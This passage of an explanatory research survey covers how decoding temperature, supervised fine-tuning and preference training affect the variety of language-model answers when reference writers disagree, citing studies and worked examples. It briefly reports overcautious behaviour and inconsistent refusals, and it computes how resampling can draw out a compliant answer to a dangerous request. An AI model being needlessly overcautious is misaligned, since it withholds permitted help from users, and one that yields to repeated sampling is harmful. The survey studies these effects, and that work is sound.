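If u counts only exact matches, the rule chooses the most likely string. With a more forgiving measure, similar answers raise one another's scores. Suppose any two different "Talk" answers have a similarity of 0.5 and all other pairs of different answers have 0. A "Talk" answer then scores 0.03 + 17 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.285, against 0.10 for "It depends on your situation." But if the measure gave the stock answer a similarity of 0.3 to every specific answer, the stock answer would score 0.37 and a "Talk" answer only 0.315. The method therefore avoids blandness only if the similarity measure doesn't rate vague answers as similar to many specific ones.

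### Loops and the limits of the explanation

In open-ended writing, searching for probable text produced repeating loops, which are worse than stock phrases. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model from OpenAI, continue 5,000 passages. Greedy decoding ended in a repeating loop in 73.66% of cases and beam search in 28.94%, compared with 0.28% for human text. The beam-search output was also far more predictable to the model than human text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step, was 1.48, compared with 12.38 for human text.

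Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text seldom stays highly predictable for long. That fits with split probability, but the loops need another explanation. People almost never write them, so a model that gives a phrase more probability each time it repeats has learned a pattern that human text doesn't have. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attribute the loops to the likelihood objective itself. They report that changing the loss made the text less repetitive, even with greedy or beam search.

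Sampling from the full distribution, by contrast, produced text that was too unpredictable, with a perplexity of 22.73. The text was often incoherent because there is a sizeable chance of picking one of the thousands of unlikely tokens. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. Its perplexity was 13.13, close to that of human text.

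### What temperature changes in current models

If split probability were the whole explanation, sampling at temperature 1 would restore the variety of the training data. Wu and Farnia tested this in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026), using three families of pretrained models whose training data is public. They compared the models' continuations with those in the data, using a measure that works like a count of distinguishable outputs, adjusted for differences between prompts.

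| Model family | Greedy decoding | Sampling | Training data | Share of the gap that sampling closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 219 | 297 | 339 | 66% |
| Pythia | 176 | 242 | 263 | 76% |
| GPT-Neo | 179 | 239 | 260 | 73% |

So decoding accounted for most of the missing variety, and the learned distribution accounted for the rest. However, these models are not assistants, and the continuations were only two to four tokens long.

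Assistants can be highly repetitive even when their responses are sampled. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each at temperature 1. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses. In the flatmate example, the stock answer is the most likely one at only 10% because the remaining probability is split among other answers. The river has a large majority across many different wordings, so competition between exact strings can't explain it.

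It is unknown whether people are less repetitive than the models. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. They tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Their paper critiques Jiang and colleagues, who had described metaphors for time as forming two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues instead found one dominant image and many rare ones.

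Models' choices of single words are similarly concentrated. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) gave six open models a test that asks for words as unrelated to each other as possible. Each model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of its output on average, at temperatures between 0.9 and 1.2. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most frequent words in all three model families. Temperature may affect style even less. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic difference in style between temperatures of 0 and 1.

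Raising the temperature above 1 flattens a narrow distribution, but it also raises the probability of bad tokens. Suppose two good tokens have a probability of 49.5% each and 10,000 bad ones share the remaining 1%. At a temperature of 1.2, the bad tokens' combined share rises to about 8%, and at 1.5 it rises to about 44%. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result. They also measured recall, the share of good human-like output that a model can produce. On story writing and programming contests, raising the temperature barely improved recall, if at all, before reducing it.

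Higher temperatures look better on other measures. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that diversity rose steadily up to a temperature of 2, although a count of differences between answers can rise without the answers being good. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, higher temperatures largely stopped two models from giving the same answer to some questions every time. One of them, Phi-3 with assigned personas, still varied too little at every setting. Low temperatures remain useful for suppressing mistakes that a minority of writers make.

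Rewording the request can produce answers that are rare under the plain prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on twelve topics, for example by asking for the work of a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labelling model could classify. But more responses were unclassifiable, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

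The remaining narrowness may come from preference training, which rewards the answers that raters choose, rather than from imitation. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that raters favour conventional answers even among equally correct ones. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that preference training removed 23% of the base model's variety in one version of Olmo 3 but only 4% in another.

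## How much variety does fine-tuning remove?

Given enough answers, the model that maximizes likelihood reproduces the writers' frequencies, so it is as varied as they are. But Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that when each prompt has one target answer, the best-fitting model gives that answer probability 1, provided the model can represent any distribution.

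Matching the writers' frequencies gives the lowest average loss over all the answers that writers might give, whereas putting probability 1 on each reference gives the lowest loss on the answers in the dataset. During one pass over a large dataset, every reference is new to the model, so the updates are a fair sample of those that all possible answers would produce. A second pass repeats the same references, and its updates increasingly push the model towards those exact strings.

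### One update, then four more

The four-token example from the first section shows how much repetition matters. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third token as the reference, one update changes the logits in proportion to

[−0.4, −0.3, +0.8, −0.1]

Li and colleagues describe this update as three transfers. Each alternative token passes the reference token an amount of logit equal to the alternative's own probability:

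0.4 × [−1, 0, 1, 0] + 0.3 × [0, −1, 1, 0] + 0.1 × [0, 0, 1, −1]

(The paper prints the vector after 0.4 as [−1, 0, 0, 1]. That is a slip, since the sum would then raise the fourth token's logit by 0.3 instead of lowering it.)

With a learning rate of 1, which is far larger than developers use, the probabilities become about 0.26, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.09. One way to measure variety is the chance that two independent draws match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities. It rises only from 0.30 to 0.31, because the reference was an unlikely token. Further updates on the same reference get smaller but never reach zero. Four more raise its probability to 0.63, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.84, and the chance of a match reaches 0.71.

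### Unbiased and still repetitive

Skobelev and colleagues derive a formula for how the chance of a match in a fine-tuned model differs from that of its writers. Imagine collecting many datasets from the same writers and fine-tuning a separate model on each. Let p be the writers' probabilities for one prompt, and b the difference between the models' average probabilities and p. The average chance of a match is then

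Σp² + V + Σb² + 2Σpb

where Σp² is the writers' own chance of a match and V is the variance of the probabilities from one model to the next, summed over the possible answers.

Suppose each dataset contains one answer to the flatmate request, and each model memorises it. Then 60% of the models always give direct advice and 40% always ask a question. Their average is exactly 60/40, so the procedure has no bias towards either kind of answer and b is zero. The writers' chance of a match is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and the variance is 0.48. These add up to a model's chance of a match, which is 1 because each model gives the same answer on every draw. If a model instead learned one split from 1,000 requests that it treated as alike, the variance would fall to about 0.0005 and the chance of a match to about 0.52.

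Bias can make a model too varied. Suppose a pretrained model spreads its probability evenly over ten kinds of answer, eight of which the writers never use. The chance that two of its answers are the same kind is 0.1. If fine-tuning teaches it the writers' split, that chance rises to 0.52. The model becomes about five times as repetitive but loses none of the variety in the writers' answers.

Skobelev and colleagues tested the formula by training 100 small networks at each of 100 dataset sizes on two artificial languages with known probabilities. The networks erred in both directions. The survey results described earlier come from models that the researchers stopped training early, so those results don't show the effect of many passes over a small dataset.

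### What the usual measures count

Few datasets contain enough answers per prompt to measure how much the writers' answers vary, so most studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The studies also measure variety in different ways, which can give conflicting results.

Self-BLEU compares each of a model's answers with its other answers to the same prompt, using the word-overlap score BLEU. A higher score means the answers are more alike. Paraphrases such as "Talk to her this week" and "Raise it with your flatmate in the next few days" count as very different, and incoherent text can also score as varied. Karouzos and colleagues found a clear case of varied wording with similar content in Olmo 3, an open model family. When one trained version wrote stories, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between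 stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures variety by content. It sorts k sampled answers into groups of equivalent ones and counts the groups, according to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025). The count ignores group size, so ten answers split nine to one count as two distinct answers, as do ten split five to five. If fine-tuning moved the flatmate answers from a 60/40 split to 90/10, the average count in ten samples would fall only from 1.99 to 1.65. A group of useless answers also adds to the count, so the benchmark scores usefulness separately.

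For tasks with checkable answers, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Suppose one model solves each of two problems on half its attempts, while another always solves the first problem and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's pass@10 is 99.9%, while the second's is still 50%. Karouzos and colleagues saw a milder version of this on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. One version of Olmo 3 solved 87.7% of the tasks with one attempt and 95.7% with sixteen, while another solved fewer with one attempt (81.2%) but more with sixteen (98.2%). However, pass@k can also rise because a model gets more accurate, and it doesn't measure whether a model finds different correct solutions to the same problem.

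### Before and after Alpaca

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) make the broadest before-and-after comparison in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned six general-purpose models with ordinary cross-entropy on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with written answers, then tested them on short instructions and story continuations. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 5 for coherence, consistency and fluency.

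| Model | Small prompts: Self-BLEU | Small prompts: quality | Short stories: Self-BLEU | Short stories: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.9 → 45.0 | 3.8 → 4.3 | 12.3 → 24.5 | 3.7 → 4.8 |
| Mistral-12B | 12.7 → 44.5 | 3.8 → 4.2 | 11.4 → 22.5 | 3.9 → 4.8 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.4 → 35.9 | 2.6 → 3.8 | 9.3 → 23.8 | 2.9 → 3.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.2 → 44.5 | 3.5 → 4.2 | 11.5 → 22.6 | 3.5 → 4.7 |
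| Phi-4-14B | 17.6 → 46.6 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 13.8 → 24.8 | 3.4 → 4.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 31.5 → 44.9 | 3.8 → 4.1 | 24.9 → 22.3 | 2.9 → 4.6 |

The answers became more alike in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and quality rose in all twelve. The exception was Qwen-3-8B's stories, which became slightly more varied. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this to the model's earlier training, since it tried to reason step by step even without a chat format. They included OLMo, Mistral and Pythia because those models had completed only pretraining, so their results show the effect of fine-tuning most clearly.

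Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that standard fine-tuning inherently reduces diversity, but their results could also mean that the models were learning the variety of the Alpaca answers. In that case the models should approach a common level, and they seem to. On stories, their scores ranged from 9.3 to 24.9 before fine-tuning and from 22.3 to 24.8 afterward. Qwen-3-8B started slightly above the common level on stories and moved down to it. On small prompts, five of the six models finished within about two points of each other. Using the same training settings for every model could also have produced the similar endpoints, and the comparison does not measure how varied Alpaca's writers would have been.

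Some of the lost variety was worthless. Pretrained models often produce answers that don't address the request, and ten irrelevant answers overlap less than ten relevant ones. Self-BLEU measures overlap, so it can't by itself distinguish the loss of irrelevant answers from the loss of good alternatives.

### Neglect and forgetting

Klypa and Cherednichenko propose two causes for the decline. The first is that the model neglects patterns that are rare in the fine-tuning data. If one writer in a hundred suggests a cleaning rota, the model may learn the common kinds of advice and suggest a rota much less than 1% of the time. The second is that the model forgets what it learned in pretraining. Perhaps the pretrained model could also draft a note to the flatmate, but none of the references contained one, and fine-tuning made that answer less likely.

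Whether these are faults depends on the goal. A model that gives the rota too little probability is imitating the writers badly, and more data should help. But maximum likelihood training is meant to lower the probability of an answer that no writer gives, and more data from the same writers would lower it further. This is a loss only if the goal is to cover the whole acceptable set.

The evidence for the two causes is indirect. Klypa and Cherednichenko found that replacing cross-entropy with losses designed to counter each cause produced more varied answers. But a loss that keeps the model's probabilities flatter would increase variety regardless of what had reduced it.

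Dierking and colleagues provide more direct evidence that fine-tuning can remove abilities that the reference answers didn't require. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned copies of three models towards one side or the other. Early in the first pass through the training data, the models were already choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions, even those about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

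Every reference took the same side, and the models learned to do the same. But with further training, they also got worse at taking the opposite side when a prompt told them to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Additional fine-tuning on identification questions alone restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the models' default choices. Because the references were one-sided by design, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can have this effect, but not how large the effect is with a typical mixed dataset.

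### Similarity among deployed models

Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity exceeded 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. These results show what users receive, but deployed models have usually gone through several kinds of training, so the repetition alone doesn't show that fine-tuning is to blame.

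Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers would normally be. Jiang and colleagues gave a range of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, which mostly respond to unrelated requests, and they note that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. So the models do repeat ideas, but the lower averages between different models could come from answers that share little beyond their topic and style.

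Zhang and colleagues compared 20 leading models with human writers and found that the models were significantly less varied. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones in the same family. The comparison is evidence that finished models lack variety, but it doesn't show which stage of training causes this.

To study how people judge different answers to the same request, Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of answers. The annotators often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. Automated scorers, including the kind of reward models developers use in preference training, agreed less with people's average ratings when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed. If a scorer gives one of two equally good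 answers a higher score, later training can push the model towards that answer.

### Fine-tuning, preference training and chat format

Preference training can amplify small differences in a way that maximum likelihood does not. Dierking and colleagues give the standard result for training that rewards good answers but penalises departures from the starting model. The new probability of an answer is proportional to

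π(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

where π is the starting model's probability, r is the reward, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose a model gives direct advice 60% of the time and asks a question 40% of the time, and direct advice earns one more unit of reward. With β at 3, direct advice rises to about 97%. Fine-tuning on unlimited answers from the original writers would leave the split at 60/40. Skobelev and colleagues note that the narrowing from preference training persists as the amount of preference data grows, whereas the error from fine-tuning on too few answers shrinks with more of them.

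In practice, fine-tuning can still remove more. Karouzos and colleagues measured the average distance in meaning between 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 tasks, after each stage of training two versions of Olmo 3. Fine-tuning the "Think" version on reasoning examples written by two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety, while fine-tuning the "Instruct" version on a broader mix of sources removed 38%. Preference training then removed another 4% for Think and 23% for Instruct, and the final models kept 38% and 34%.

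This suggests that the range of sources matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. The Instruct version was fine-tuned from the Think model rather than the base model, so its fine-tuning recovered some of the variety that the Think model had lost. This shows that fine-tuning can add variety as well as remove it. The two datasets also differed in content.

Other versions skipped fine-tuning and preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, but solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

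Karouzos and colleagues also checked how much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When they compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% remained on mathematics, and less than 10% remained on the coding test HumanEval. So two tasks can lose the same percentage of variety but differ in how much of that loss is good answers rather than mistakes.

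*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) describes a test of four stages of OLMo-2-7B in which the base model received plain prompts and the later stages received their chat templates. A chat template wraps the request in markers that show who is speaking, so any difference between the base and fine-tuned models in such a test combines the effects of training and format.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) isolated the template's effect by giving the same trained model each request with and without its template. Across five models and nine tasks, the template reduced variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. One of the five models, Tulu-3-8B-SFT, is a checkpoint taken after fine-tuning but before preference training. When it completed short stories, the average distance in meaning between its answers was 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it. Preference training therefore can't be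 the only cause of the template's effect.

The template may not be the root cause either. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with chat formatting and another without. On the same story task, the copy trained with formatting scored 0.36 when prompted with its template and 0.47 without it. The copy trained and tested on plain instructions scored 0.40, closer to the lower figure. On that task, much of the gain from removing the template seems to come from using a kind of prompt the model wasn't fine-tuned on, which makes it behave more like a pretrained model. On most other tasks, though, plain training produced about as much variety as removing the template, or more.

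Removing the template from a model trained with it also made the answers worse. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39% to 24%, and the score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 31% to 16%. The copy trained on plain instructions avoided these losses, scoring 44% on GSM8K and 31% on IFEval.

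## What does a model learn when its writers disagree?

Writers can answer the same request differently for several reasons, and the reason affects what a model should learn. Some differences are about taste, such as length, tone or the order of the points. Others are about policy, meaning whether to answer, ask a question first, hedge or refuse. For example, the six writers who give advice about the flatmate and the four who ask a question differ on policy. Writers can also disagree about a fact, in which case some of them are wrong. The loss treats all three kinds of disagreement alike, because it depends only on how often each answer occurs.

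### How often people disagree, and about what

To find out why people disagree about chatbot answers, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged the same pairs of answers. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five each. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes from a list of ten. Sorted into taste, policy and fact, the causes had these frequencies:

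| Cause of disagreement | Kind | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | taste | 38% | 44% |
| Format | taste | 20% | 32% |
| Style in creative writing | taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | taste | 10% | 10% |
| A request with several valid readings | policy | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | policy | 16% | 0% |
| Doubts about what the model can do | policy | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | policy | 5% | 4% |
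| Two ways of refusing | policy | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | fact | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a dispute can have several causes. The figures are rough, since the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same pairs independently. Still, errors contributed to at most a quarter of the disputes, fewer than length did.

These figures measure how people judge finished answers, not how they write their own. An annotator who prefers the shorter of two answers might still write a long one, and the six writers who give direct advice might be happy with a colleague's reply that asks a question instead. A developer therefore can't learn from the study how often independent writers would differ.

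Annotators often disagree about policy because nobody has told them what to do. In the OpenAI paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn that annotators with vague instructions may fall back on personal biases, which can make a model overcautious or judgmental. An organisation can settle a policy dispute by choosing a rule. It can't settle a factual dispute that way, and it may have no reason to choose a rule for matters of taste.

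### One split at several temperatures

If a model has learned the flatmate split, lowering the temperature raises the share of draws that give direct advice from 60% at temperature 1 to 88% at 0.2 and 98% at 0.1. Greedy decoding always gives direct advice, so it never produces the question that four writers would have asked, and it would do the same if the writers had split 51 to 49.

Greedy decoding can be useful when the minority of writers is reckless. Suppose 5% of writers comply with a dangerous request and the rest refuse. If a model imitates them and samples at temperature 1, a user who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of getting at least one compliant answer. Greedy decoding removes that chance. But it also suppresses the answers of a sensible minority, because the decoder cannot distinguish them from careless ones.

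With three or more policies, greedy decoding can choose a response that most of the writers didn't give. For example, suppose a user asks whether two painkillers are safe to take together. Four writers answer immediately, three ask about doses and other medicines, and three decline and suggest asking a pharmacist. If each group starts its responses with a different token, greedy decoding picks the immediate answer, although six of the ten writers chose not to give one.

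### Cues that happened to separate the writers

So far the split has been the same for every prompt. In a real dataset, the model also learns which kinds of answer go with which prompts, and that pattern can come from how the developer assigned prompts to writers.

Take 1,000 requests for advice, with 600 direct answers and 400 that begin with a question. Half the requests came from a phone app and have no capital letters. By accident of scheduling, the writers who like to ask questions got most of those:

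| Request | Direct advice | Question first | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capital letters | 140 | 360 | 72% |
| Ordinary capitals | 460 | 40 | 8% |

Without using capitals, a model's best prediction is a 60/40 split for every prompt, which gives an average loss of 0.673 on the choice of opening. Using capitals can lower that loss to 0.436. Maximum likelihood therefore favours using them, even though they have nothing to do with whether a question would help. More data from the same schedule would strengthen the model's reliance on capitals.

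Greedy decoding turns this tendency into a rule, so the model asks a question whenever a request has no capitals and gives direct advice otherwise. Changing only the capitals in the flatmate request would change which response the user gets. Randomly assigning prompts to writers would remove this cue, at least on average.

Some cues are worth learning. For example, writers may ask more questions when a request leaves out something important. But if the short, vague requests are also the ones typed on phones, the data alone may not be enough to tell whether writers ask because information is missing or because of something incidental to phone typing.

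The nearest evidence from human writers is older and comes from classification. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to identify which paid crowdworker wrote each example in three datasets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, its scores for identifying the five most productive writers were between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

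Geva and colleagues then tested whether models trained on some writers' questions could answer questions from new writers. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy on questions from five groups of unseen writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. In OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, adding a small share of a withheld writer's questions to the training data raised accuracy on the rest of that writer's questions by 10 to 20 points, so the drop wasn't because prolific writers wrote harder questions. In MNLI, a much larger dataset, adding a share of the withheld writer's examples made little difference.

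Those crowdworkers wrote the model's input, so the model could detect their habits in it. In instruction tuning, a user often writes the prompt and the writer supplies only the answer. The model can then identify the writer from the prompt only if some writers got different prompts from others, as with the capital letters.

A synthetic experiment shows how much the simplicity of a cue can matter. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. In one set of runs, digits in the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus gave. On new problems, models with 474 million parameters divided their probability between the correct answer and that particular wrong one as follows:

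| What determined the wrong answer | Wrong answer's share |
|---|---|
| One digit | 35% |
| The sum of two digits | 11% |
| The sum of three digits | 8% |

The models learned the simple cue much better than the complicated ones. But the cue determined which wrong answer was given, not whether the answer was wrong, so this only loosely resembles writers choosing between two policies.

### When pooled writers beat the best one

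Disagreement can also make the model better than any of its writers. Suppose many writers answer the question of when the Great Fire of London took place. Each has a 40% chance of giving the right year, 1666, and a 5% chance of giving each of twelve wrong years. If every year is a single token and the model learns these frequencies, its accuracy at temperature 1 is 40%, the same as each writer's. At a temperature of 0.5 it becomes

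0.4² / (0.4² + 12 × 0.05²) = 0.16 / 0.19 ≈ 84%

and with greedy decoding it is 100%. Low temperature acts as a vote among the writers. The right answer doesn't need a majority, only more votes than any single wrong answer.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on chess. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of human games from Lichess, an online chess site. The training text gave the moves and the result but not the players' ratings. One network saw only games between players rated up to 1000, a second up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty, and the researchers calculated its rating from the results.

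At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy, the first two networks reached ratings of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not surpass its players. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning after a move by an average of 2.15 percentage points, according to Stockfish. Much of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions. That fits the voting explanation, because weaker players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes.

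Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model sampled at temperature 1 can't outperform the best expert. If each expert is equally likely to answer any given prompt, the model's average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't exceed the highest of them. Sampling at a low temperature can outperform the best expert when the most common answer is right on prompts where even that expert sometimes fails. If ten writers each give bad advice on a different tenth of the prompts, each is right 90% of the time, but the most common answer is always right.

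The experts' mistakes therefore have to differ. To explain why the third network failed, the researchers measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred often. Variety fell as the rating limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, while a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who does the same. This explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to establish it. The results could also mean that such a small network can't learn to play much above 1500 from move records.

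The effect also appears in text, at least when the writers are simulated. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs generated by these experts. With 100 experts who each knew about 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts.

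In that experiment, 10 million training samples gave the model many experts' views on the same facts. A fine-tuning dataset with one reference per prompt may contain only one writer's answer to an unusual question. If that writer is right 40% of the time on such questions and the model memorises the answers, the model will also be right 40% of the time, at any temperature. The model can take a majority vote among writers only if prompts are repeated or very similar, or if it can learn the same facts from many different prompts.

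### Experts who write about what they know

A vote isn't the only way to gain from several writers. Abreu and colleagues describe another, which they call skill selection, where the people who know a subject write most of the answers about it. For two writers a and b, let g be the share of answers to a prompt that each one supplies and r the average reward of those answers. A model that reproduces the mixture earns

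g_a r_a + g_b r_b = ½(r_a + r_b) + ½(g_a − g_b)(r_a − r_b)

The last term is positive when the better writer on a prompt is also the more frequent one. The model can beat both writers only if this term's average over prompts is positive.

Suppose one writer gives good answers to 90% of questions about housework and 30% of questions about tenancy law, and the other writer's rates are reversed. Each averages 60% over an even mix of questions. If each writes 80% of the answers in their stronger subject, the model gives good answers 78% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3), even at temperature 1. Like the capital letters, the topic is a cue to who wrote the answer, but it also indicates which writer is more likely to be right. The proof in *Transcendence* rules out this kind of gain by assuming that every expert is equally likely to answer each prompt.

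### What a vote cannot correct

Voting fails when many writers make the same mistake. Suppose 45% of writers date the Great Fire to 1665, confusing it with the plague of the year before, and 40% give the right year. A model that imitates them is right 40% of the time when sampled at temperature 1, and never right with greedy decoding. Hiring more writers with the same confusion wouldn't help. Abreu and colleagues say that people outside a field often share misconceptions, so a majority isn't always reliable.

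Krestnikov compared random errors with shared ones, keeping the number of errors the same. Each training problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some datasets the wrong solution contained a random error, and in others every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. With greedy decoding, models of 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training on data with random errors and 35.5% after training on data with shared ones.

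Part of this difference arises because random errors divide the probability of being wrong among many answers. To remove that effect, Krestnikov added up the probability of every error the generator could have produced. The correct answer then had 59% of the total after training on random errors, where matching the training frequencies would have given 50%. After training on the shared rule, it had about 49%. So the models modestly preferred the correct answer over scattered errors, but not over a consistent one. When solutions using the shared rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40 in the data, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons. At 80 to 20, they preferred it in 90%.

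Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model that already favours some answers. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) reports that when a base model is confident in a wrong answer, training on the reference answers tends not to correct it. A misconception that is common on the web could therefore survive fine-tuning even if most of the hired writers give the correct answer.

Human annotators also share blind spots. When Mu and colleagues had people rank answers to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured answers that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. If writers from one country all include their own hotline, sampling at low temperature makes the model even more likely to give that number.

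When writers disagree about taste, following the majority doesn't correct any mistakes. If 60% of writers prefer long answers, greedy decoding may always give long ones, even though the other 40% weren't wrong. The same is true of many policy choices, including the one about the flatmate. An argument for low temperature based on chess, where Stockfish can score every move, doesn't carry over to questions that have no comparable score.

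### Human writers, refusals and clarifying questions

There is very little direct evidence about instruction tuning on conflicting references written by people. Abreu and colleagues used programs as the writers, as did Krestnikov, and the chess players supplied moves rather than written answers. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on several human answers per question, but they measured length and variety rather than whether the answers conflicted on policy or fact.

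Surveys give clearer evidence of human disagreement. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how groups of people divide their answers to 3,362 survey questions. Fine-tuning reduced the gap between predicted and actual distributions by up to 46% compared with earlier methods. The improvement carried over to new surveys and new groups, so models can learn to predict how people disagree on questions outside their training data. However, the respondents chose from fixed options, and the training data included each group's distribution of answers, which a single written reference doesn't include.

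Conflicting reference answers may make a model refuse inconsistently, but this link is unproven. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, twenty times each, at temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, labels differed across five runs for 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. The changes at temperature 0 probably come from small numerical differences between runs and inconsistent labelling.

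Instability was highest where the right policy was least clear. For 89% of copyright requests, fewer than 16 of 20 responses agreed, but this happened for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. One would expect this pattern if the people who supplied the training answers had disagreed about copyright. But Larsen did not examine the models' training data, and the models had also gone through other kinds of safety training. The number of changes is also a poor measure of the size of any split. If a model complied with every request 5% of the time and otherwise refused, five draws would include both compliance and refusal for about 23% of requests.

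Clarifying questions are closer to the flatmate example, and current models seldom ask them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise ambiguous questions but usually answer them anyway. Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions without added context. If 40% of reference writers had asked for clarification first on such questions, a faithful model sampled at temperature 1 would ask far more often than 5% of the time.

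The shortage of clarifying questions could come from the writers, the decoding settings or a later stage of training. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compared models that were only fine-tuned with models that also received preference training. The models with preference training made fewer attempts to establish what the other person meant, a category that includes clarifying questions.

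Automated judges may add to the shortage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a language model score answers to underspecified requests. Answers that covered several readings averaged 8.48 out of 10, while answers that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. In six disputed cases from a standard benchmark, one model asked a question, and that model lost five of the six. A developer who uses such a judge to choose reference answers could discard the four answers to the flatmate request that start with a question before fine-tuning.

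## Should the references be made to agree?

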